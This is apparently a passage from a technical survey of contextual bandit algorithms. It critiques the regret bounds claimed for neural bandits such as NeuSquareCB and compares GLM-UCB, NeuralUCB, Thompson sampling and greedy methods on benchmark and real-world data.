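This bound does not depend on the number of weights, the number of features or the effective dimension. Ignoring constants, it is about 141,000 clicks for 20 articles and a million readers, while the layered neural bound for ten features was T^0.95, or about 501,000. The lower bound of order T^0.95 for kernel bandits doesn't rule out the smaller figure, because it applies to a continuum of actions, where the number of actions K is infinite.

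Foster and Rakhlin show that T^(3/4) is the best possible rate for networks limited only by the norms of their weights, even with two actions. A smaller bound needs another assumption about the rewards.

Deb and colleagues, whose objections to NeuralUCB's bound were discussed earlier, claim a better rate. Their algorithm, NeuSquareCB, is SquareCB with a wide network. It trains the network with one gradient step per round and adds a small random perturbation to the network's output. They state that R is of order log T and the regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithms. The theorem holds for any reward function with values between 0 and 1, and for contexts chosen by an adversary, as long as the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays above some λ₀ > 0.

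NeuFastCB uses log-loss and the action-selection rule of FastCB, a variant of SquareCB that explores less when the best action has a small predicted loss. Its claimed regret bound is √(KL*) + K, up to logarithms, where L* is the total loss of the best policy. If a news site counts a non-click as a loss of 1 and only 5% of readers click under the best policy, L* is 95% of T, so the bound is barely better than √(KT). The log-loss theorem also requires rewards strictly between 0 and 1, so it doesn't cover clicks, which are recorded as 0 or 1.

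### Why the √(KT) claim fails

Deb and colleagues base their result on the argument that the total squared loss on the observed rewards is of order log T. But if readers click an article 10% of the time, even a perfect forecaster, which predicts 0.1, has an average squared loss of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per round. Over a million rounds this adds up to 90,000, while log T is about 14. The total grows in proportion to T unless the rewards have almost no noise.

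The theorem fails even without noise. Suppose each round offers two actions whose feature vectors are perpendicular to each other and to all earlier ones. Before the first round, a separate fair coin flip for each pair determines which action has reward 1 and which has reward 0. Perpendicular inputs have clearly different gradients, so the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays bounded away from zero and the assumptions hold. But earlier rounds give no information about the next coin flip, so every learner loses ½ per round on average. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected regret is 5,000, whereas √(KT) is about 141.

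The proof goes wrong in its treatment of each round's loss. It uses two properties:

- The loss has a unique minimizer.
- The loss grows at least like (μ/2) times the squared distance from that minimizer, where μ does not depend on the width.

The regression bound then contains (log T)/μ. The proof needs both properties because it compares the learner's weights with the best fixed weights by measuring each one's distance from the same minimizer.

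A single reward cannot determine a million weights, so without the perturbation the loss has many minimizers. Deb and colleagues perturb the output with about 8 log m vectors of random signs, where m is the width, and argue that this makes the minimizer unique. They prove that the required curvature holds with high probability in one fixed direction in weight space, but then apply the result to all directions at once. With m = 1,000, 100 inputs and two hidden layers, there are 1,101,000 weights and 56 sign vectors. The directions perpendicular to all 56 vectors form a subspace of at least 1,100,944 dimensions, and the perturbation adds no curvature there.

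Using many more sign vectors doesn't help. Averaged over all possible signs, the perturbation equals a ridge penalty proportional to ‖θ − θ₀‖²/√m. The minimizer is then unique, but in most directions the loss grows only at a rate of order 1/√m. So μ must also be of order 1/√m, and the bound becomes √m log T. The paper requires a width of at least order T⁵, so √m is at least of order T^2.5. Deb and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that the growth condition avoids it, but the curvature at a unique minimizer limits how fast the loss can grow around it.

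The regression bound also contains twice the loss of the best network in hindsight. The paper sets this term to zero because a wide network can fit any rewards after the fact, including their noise. To keep its loss within order log T of that network's loss, a learner would have to predict the noise in advance.

A weaker result holds for a linearized network when the rewards have no noise. If θ* gives every reward exactly, a gradient step with a small step size reduces the squared distance to θ* by at least the step size times the squared error. The initial squared distance is S², so R is at most of order S² and the regret is at most of order S√(KT). In the coin example, S² is of order T, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be.

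With noise, √K T^(3/4) remains the general bound for rewards with bounded S. If the effective dimension d̃ is small, ridge regression on the gradients at the starting weights is a better oracle. Its R is of order S² plus the log-determinant of the kernel matrix, which gives regret of order √(d̃KT), up to logarithms. In the earlier example with ten types of context, d̃ = 8.6 and S = 1, the bound comes to about 76,000 clicks for a million readers, compared with 340,000 for NeuralUCB.

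## How do these algorithms perform on real data?

In published tests on real data, the best algorithm usually explores far less than its regret proof requires. A learner that never explores on purpose often does about as well, although it sometimes fails badly.

### Generalized linear bandits on forest and advertising data

Filippi and colleagues tested GLM-UCB on the Forest Cover Type data, which records the type of tree growing at 581,012 points. They kept the numerical variables, added a constant to get 11 features, and grouped the points into 32 clusters. Each cluster was an action, with its centre as the feature vector. The reward was 1 for a spruce or fir and 0 for any other tree. The learner had to find the best cluster, where spruce and fir make up 99.2% of the points, compared with 36.7% across the whole data set.

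The logistic model is only roughly right for these data, since it misclassifies 29.3% of the points even when fitted to all of them. GLM-UCB still had by far the lowest average regret over 10,000 rounds, compared with a UCB algorithm that ignores the features and an ε-greedy learner that fits a logistic regression and plays at random in 10% of rounds. The ε-greedy learner sometimes found the best cluster quickly, but its regret varied a lot between runs. GLM-UCB played only a few of the clusters because it could use results from one cluster to estimate the rewards of others.

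This version of GLM-UCB used the smaller bonus from the large-sample argument, because the theorem's bonus had done poorly in preliminary runs.

Their second test used an internet provider's records of which advertisements people clicked. The 80 actions were pairs of a page category and an advertisement category. Each round showed the chosen pair to 50 users and counted the clicks, 0.15 on average, so the model had a Poisson link. GLM-UCB again performed best, but its lead over plain UCB was smaller. The features carried little information about clicks, and even a Poisson regression on the whole data set failed to identify the best pair.

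Neither test included a linear bandit, so they don't show how much the link function helps. The benefit depends on how curved the link is over the scores that occur. Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, simulated logistic rewards with 20 features and 50 actions for 10,000 rounds. LinUCB, the optimistic linear algorithm with a tuned bonus, had the lowest average regret, 177. The feature and weight vectors had length 1, so every score lay between −1 and 1, where the slope of the logistic curve varies only from 0.20 to 0.25. A linear model ranks actions well in that range. The curve bends much more when click rates are near one in a thousand.

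### Turning classification data into bandit problems

Most tests of neural bandits start from a classification data set, in which every example has a correct label. Each label becomes an action. The learner sees an example, picks a label, and gets a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. After a mistake, it isn't told which label was correct. Each action usually gets its own feature vector, made by copying the example's features into that action's block of coordinates and filling the other blocks with zeros.

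Regret in these tests is the number of mistakes, so it measures the learner against a perfect classifier. On a hard data set, regret therefore grows in proportion to T even for a learner that finds the best model in its class.

Zhou and colleagues ran NeuralUCB ten times on each of four such data sets, for 15,000 rounds per run: Covertype (the forest data with all seven types of tree), MagicTelescope (two classes of telescope signal), Shuttle (seven classes) and MNIST (images of the ten digits). NeuralUCB had substantially lower regret than the linear methods, and a network with ε-greedy exploration had regret between the two. LinUCB failed on nearly all of the tasks, including three simulated ones, while GLM-UCB with a logistic link learned some of them.

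*A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Loh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ranking on the same four data sets. LinUCB and SquareCB with a linear model did well on three of them, and NeuralUCB stood out only on MNIST. On MagicTelescope, NeuralUCB soon started repeating a single action. Loh and colleagues did not standardize the inputs. They also trained every algorithm on one part of the data before counting mistakes on 1,000 new examples, while Zhou and colleagues counted mistakes from the first round. Either difference could change the ranking, so neither result settles whether a network is worth using on data of this kind.

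Anand and Liaw compared several ways of exploring with a network. One was Thompson sampling with Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient descent so that the weights wander among good fits instead of settling on one. Feel-good Thompson sampling also favours weights that predict high rewards. For a reward r and a prediction f, it changes the squared loss to

η(f − r)² − λ min(b, f),

where λ sets the strength of the optimism and b caps it. For linear rewards this improves the regret bound of Thompson sampling from order d^1.5 √T to d√T. The table gives the average number of mistakes over five runs of 10,000 rounds (15,000 for Covertype).

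| Data set | Langevin sampling | Feel-good version | ε-greedy network | NeuralUCB, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,457 | 3,505 | 2,658 | 2,444 |
| Covertype | 7,594 | 7,568 | 4,629 | 4,798 |
| MagicTelescope | 2,220 | 2,198 | 2,005 | 2,112 |
| Mushroom | 351 | 435 | 154 | 214 |
| Shuttle | 210 | 214 | 372 | 2,981 |
| MNIST | 1,706 | 2,882 | 1,905 | 1,719 |

The ε-greedy network, the simplest method, made the fewest mistakes on three of the six data sets. Anand and Liaw suggest that training on small random batches already adds enough noise for the network to explore. The narrow leads on Adult and MNIST are weak evidence because each method had only five runs. On Shuttle, NeuralUCB averaged 2,981 mistakes with a standard deviation of 4,226, so a few very bad runs must account for most of that average.

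The feel-good term did not help much. Feel-good sampling was clearly worse on Adult and MNIST and was never the best method. According to the paper's abstract, it generally beats ordinary Thompson sampling on linear and logistic rewards, but with λ = 0.5, the value in the main comparison, the feel-good term raised regret for all five samplers on linear rewards and for four of the five on logistic rewards. A smaller value can help. In a linear simulation with 20 features, λ = 0.1 reduced the average regret of Langevin sampling from 63 to 51, while λ = 1 raised it to 613.

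### When greedy choice explores enough

If contexts vary enough, a greedy learner tries every action without deliberate exploration. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved this for two actions, each with its own weight vector, when contexts are independent draws from one distribution. A greedy learner plays action 1 whenever xᵀ(θ̂₁ − θ̂₂) is positive, meaning that the context x lies on one side of a plane through the origin.

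The covariate diversity condition requires the contexts on either side of any plane through the origin to vary in all d directions. Formally, for any vector u, let M be the average of x xᵀ over all contexts, with x xᵀ counted as zero whenever xᵀu is negative. The smallest eigenvalue of M must be at least some fixed λ₀ > 0. Contexts drawn uniformly from a ball around the origin satisfy this, and so do contexts whose features are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1.

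Under this condition the greedy learner gets varied data on both actions, whatever its current estimates are. The smallest eigenvalue of each action's design matrix grows in proportion to the round number t, so the estimates are off by about 1/√t. The learner then chooses wrongly only when the two expected rewards differ by less than about 1/√t. Bastani and colleagues assume that gaps this small occur with probability of order 1/√t. The expected regret of round t is therefore of order 1/√t × 1/√t = 1/t, which adds up to order log T over T rounds, the best rate any algorithm can achieve in this setting.

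The result also holds for generalized linear rewards, but the constant contains the cube of the link function's largest inverse slope over scores up to twice the usual limit S. With the logistic link and S = 3, that inverse slope is about 405 and its cube about 66 million. Even so, greedy choice had far lower regret than GLM-UCB over 2,000 rounds in simulations with two actions and logistic rewards.

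The condition fails whenever the features include a constant. If u is −1 on the constant and 0 elsewhere, xᵀu is −1 for every context, so the matrix is zero. Yet most models need a constant for each action, because some articles are more popular than others with all readers. After a few unlucky results, a greedy learner can estimate such a low constant for an article that it never shows that article again.

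The argument can also fail with a third action. If that action's estimated weights are the average of the other two actions' weights, its estimated reward is always between theirs, so the learner never ranks it above both.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated linear rewards with two actions and three features, using 1,000 random problems of 10,000 rounds each. The greedy learner had the lowest regret without a constant term, but with one its average regret grew in proportion to T because it got stuck on some problems. Their remedy, Greedy-First, starts greedily and monitors the smallest eigenvalue of each action's design matrix. If any of these eigenvalues falls below λ₀t/4, the algorithm switches to a method that explores. With a constant term, Greedy-First switched in 69 of the 1,000 runs when the competing algorithms had correct prior information and in 139 when they did not, and it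 had the lowest regret in both cases.

They then ran linear methods on four medical data sets, converted to bandits in the usual way. The greedy learner and Greedy-First did best on EEG and eye-movement data. On fetal heart monitoring data, the greedy learner got stuck, and Greedy-First did best.

The fourth data set covered dosing of warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose differs between patients. The greedy learner had the lowest regret but never gave anyone the high dose. Few patients need that dose, so never trying it added little regret over the patients in the data set. A doctor would judge the algorithm differently, because every patient who needed the high dose got the wrong one. Bastani and colleagues note that the greedy learner would do poorly if mistakes with high-dose patients counted for more.

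The largest comparison, *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (first released in 2018, published in 2021), used 524 public classification data sets. According to Bastani and colleagues' summary, the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of them.

Converted classification data suit greedy choice, however, because the examples usually arrive in random order, they vary a lot, and most labels are the correct answer for a good share of them. A news site that adds a story every few minutes and gets one click per hundred showings has much less varied data on each action. The result on converted data is good evidence that greedy choice is a strong baseline, but little evidence of how it performs when the best action is rare or new.

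### A benchmark that punishes too little exploration

*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compares ways to do Thompson sampling with neural networks and introduces the Wheel problem as a test. Each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1. One of the five actions is safe and gives a reward of about 1.2 everywhere. In the inner part of the disc, up to radius δ, the other four give about 1.0. In the outer ring, one of those four gives about 50, and which one depends on the quadrant. A learner that settles on the safe action never finds these large rewards. The ring contains a fraction 1 − δ² of the contexts, which is 75% for δ = 0.5 but only 2% for δ = 0.99.

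Many methods for this problem treat only the last layer of the network as uncertain. NeuralLinear, one of the methods in the 2018 comparison, trains a network and then does Bayesian linear regression on the outputs of its last hidden layer. This takes little compute, but it ignores the uncertainty in the earlier layers, so the method's uncertainty estimates are too small.

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, restore some of the missing uncertainty. They use least squares to approximate the gradients with respect to the earlier weights as a linear function of the last-layer features. This gives a small matrix that rescales the features, and the regression then runs as before. They prove that the resulting uncertainty is never smaller than the plain last layer's. The table shows regret on the Wheel as a percentage of random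 play's regret, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain last layer | 1.20 | 5.30 | 55.8 |
| NeuralLinear | 1.10 | 4.32 | 52.6 |
| Variational last layer | 0.46 | 2.54 | 24.4 |
| Richer last layer | 0.48 | 2.60 | 21.8 |

The variational last layer method learns a distribution over the last layer's weights during training. The figures for this method and NeuralLinear come from an earlier paper, so small differences between rows may not be meaningful, but the gap between the first and last rows is large at every difficulty. Always playing the safe action would score about 104 at δ = 0.99, slightly worse than random play.

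The Wheel is an extreme case because one reward is about 40 times larger than the safe one and is available only in a small region. Methods can therefore rank differently on it than on classification data, where an ε-greedy network does well.

### Rewards that change over time

The theorems for generalized linear and neural bandits assume that the reward function stays fixed, but rewards drifted in two recent applications.

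Loh and colleagues tested their algorithm, C₃, on click records from Microsoft's news service. The context was how often a reader had visited each news category. Up to eight articles were available at each visit, each described by 64 numbers computed from its title. C₃ estimates an article's click probability by averaging the outcomes of similar reader-article pairs, and explores more where it has few such pairs. Every 100 steps it deletes about a fifth of its stored examples at random, so old clicks gradually lose influence.

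C₃ got 12.4% more clicks than the competing algorithms, which included linear and neural bandits adapted to changing rewards. At first it did worse than a standard recommendation network that doesn't explore or adapt, but it did better as click rates drifted. C₃'s regret bound assumes fixed rewards, so the bound doesn't apply to this test.

*Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a neural bandit to choose training examples for language models. The model writes several answers to a math problem, a program checks them, and an update makes the correct ones more likely. Usually every answer goes into one update and is then discarded. The bandit treats each answer as an action and selects which ones to train on.

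Ten numbers describe each answer, including whether it was correct, how long it is, how uncertain the model was, and how often the model has trained on it. A small network uses these numbers to predict how much training on the answer will help. The reward is the change in the model's average score from one batch of problems to the next, with a penalty if its outputs become too random. The system follows an ε-greedy schedule, mostly choosing the answers with the highest predictions and otherwise the newest ones.

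The experiments covered three sizes of the Qwen3 model, three training methods and two versions of the bandit. One version chose among new answers to the same problem, and the other could also reuse answers from earlier rounds. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose in 16 of the 18 combinations and fell in the other two, by a relative 0.4% and 1.7%. The largest gain, from 25.9 to 30.0, was for the smallest model. Choosing only among new answers cut the time spent on model updates by about half. Choosing answers at random gave worse results than ordinary training, so the gains don't come just from using fewer examples.

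The accompanying theorem gives regret of order √T, but for a simplified case in which a very wide network picks one answer per round, while the real system uses a small network to pick many. Regret in the theorem compares each choice with the answer that would have most helped the model produced by earlier choices. Picking the most helpful answer each round need not lead to the best final model, so low regret wouldn't guarantee good training even if the theorem applied to the real system.

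### What practitioners change in the neural algorithms

NeuralUCB's theorem doesn't cover the algorithm as people run it. The table compares the theorem's requirements with what Zhou and colleagues did on the four classification data sets.

| Ingredient | Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | a high power of T | 100 |
| Matrix V | all entries | diagonal only |
| Bonus factor | a formula that grows with the data | a constant, the best of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 |
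| Penalty λ | at least 1 | between 0.0001 and 0.1 |
| Training | every round, with steps on all the data | every 100 rounds after round 2,000, with 1,000 steps on batches of 500 |

Each change has a practical reason. On MNIST, for example, the full matrix V would have about 600 billion entries.

Keeping only the diagonal can badly distort the widths. Suppose two weights have had the same gradient, 1, in each of 100 rounds, and λ = 1. An action with gradient (1, 1) has width 0.10, while an action with gradient (1, −1), a direction the learner has never tried, has width 1.41. With the diagonal matrix, both have width 0.14. The learner then has no extra reason to try the second action, and the true weights can easily lie outside the resulting confidence set.

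In the proof, training can move the weights by at most √(t/(mλ)) after t rounds, where m is the number of units and λ is the penalty. After 15,000 rounds with 100 units, this limit is about 12 for λ = 1. With the small penalty λ = 0.0001, it is about 1,200, which is too large to keep the gradients nearly constant.

Other implementations, such as Anand and Liaw's Langevin sampler, also keep training from the current weights instead of starting over each round. This saves computation and lets the network learn useful features, but the features then change during the run. The confidence set assumes that one fixed weight vector predicts the rewards from nearly fixed features. If the network changes its representation of an article, old data may carry little information about the new representation, although V still counts them in full. The version of NeuralUCB in Anand and Liaw's tests has the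 same problem. It computes widths from the last hidden layer, so its bonus differs from the one in the NeuralUCB theorem.

Tuning the bonus also makes the results harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues ran each algorithm with several settings and reported the best result. This treats all algorithms alike, but a live site has only one run and can't choose the bonus after seeing the regret, so it should expect higher regret from an untuned algorithm than they reported.

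The regret guarantee would not be useful at this scale even if the algorithm were run exactly as analysed. The Covertype test has 15,000 rounds and seven actions. With λ = 1, S = 1, a noise constant of ½ and a failure probability of 1%, the theorem's regret bound would be below 15,000 only if the effective dimension were about 4 or less, even with a wide enough network and perfect training.
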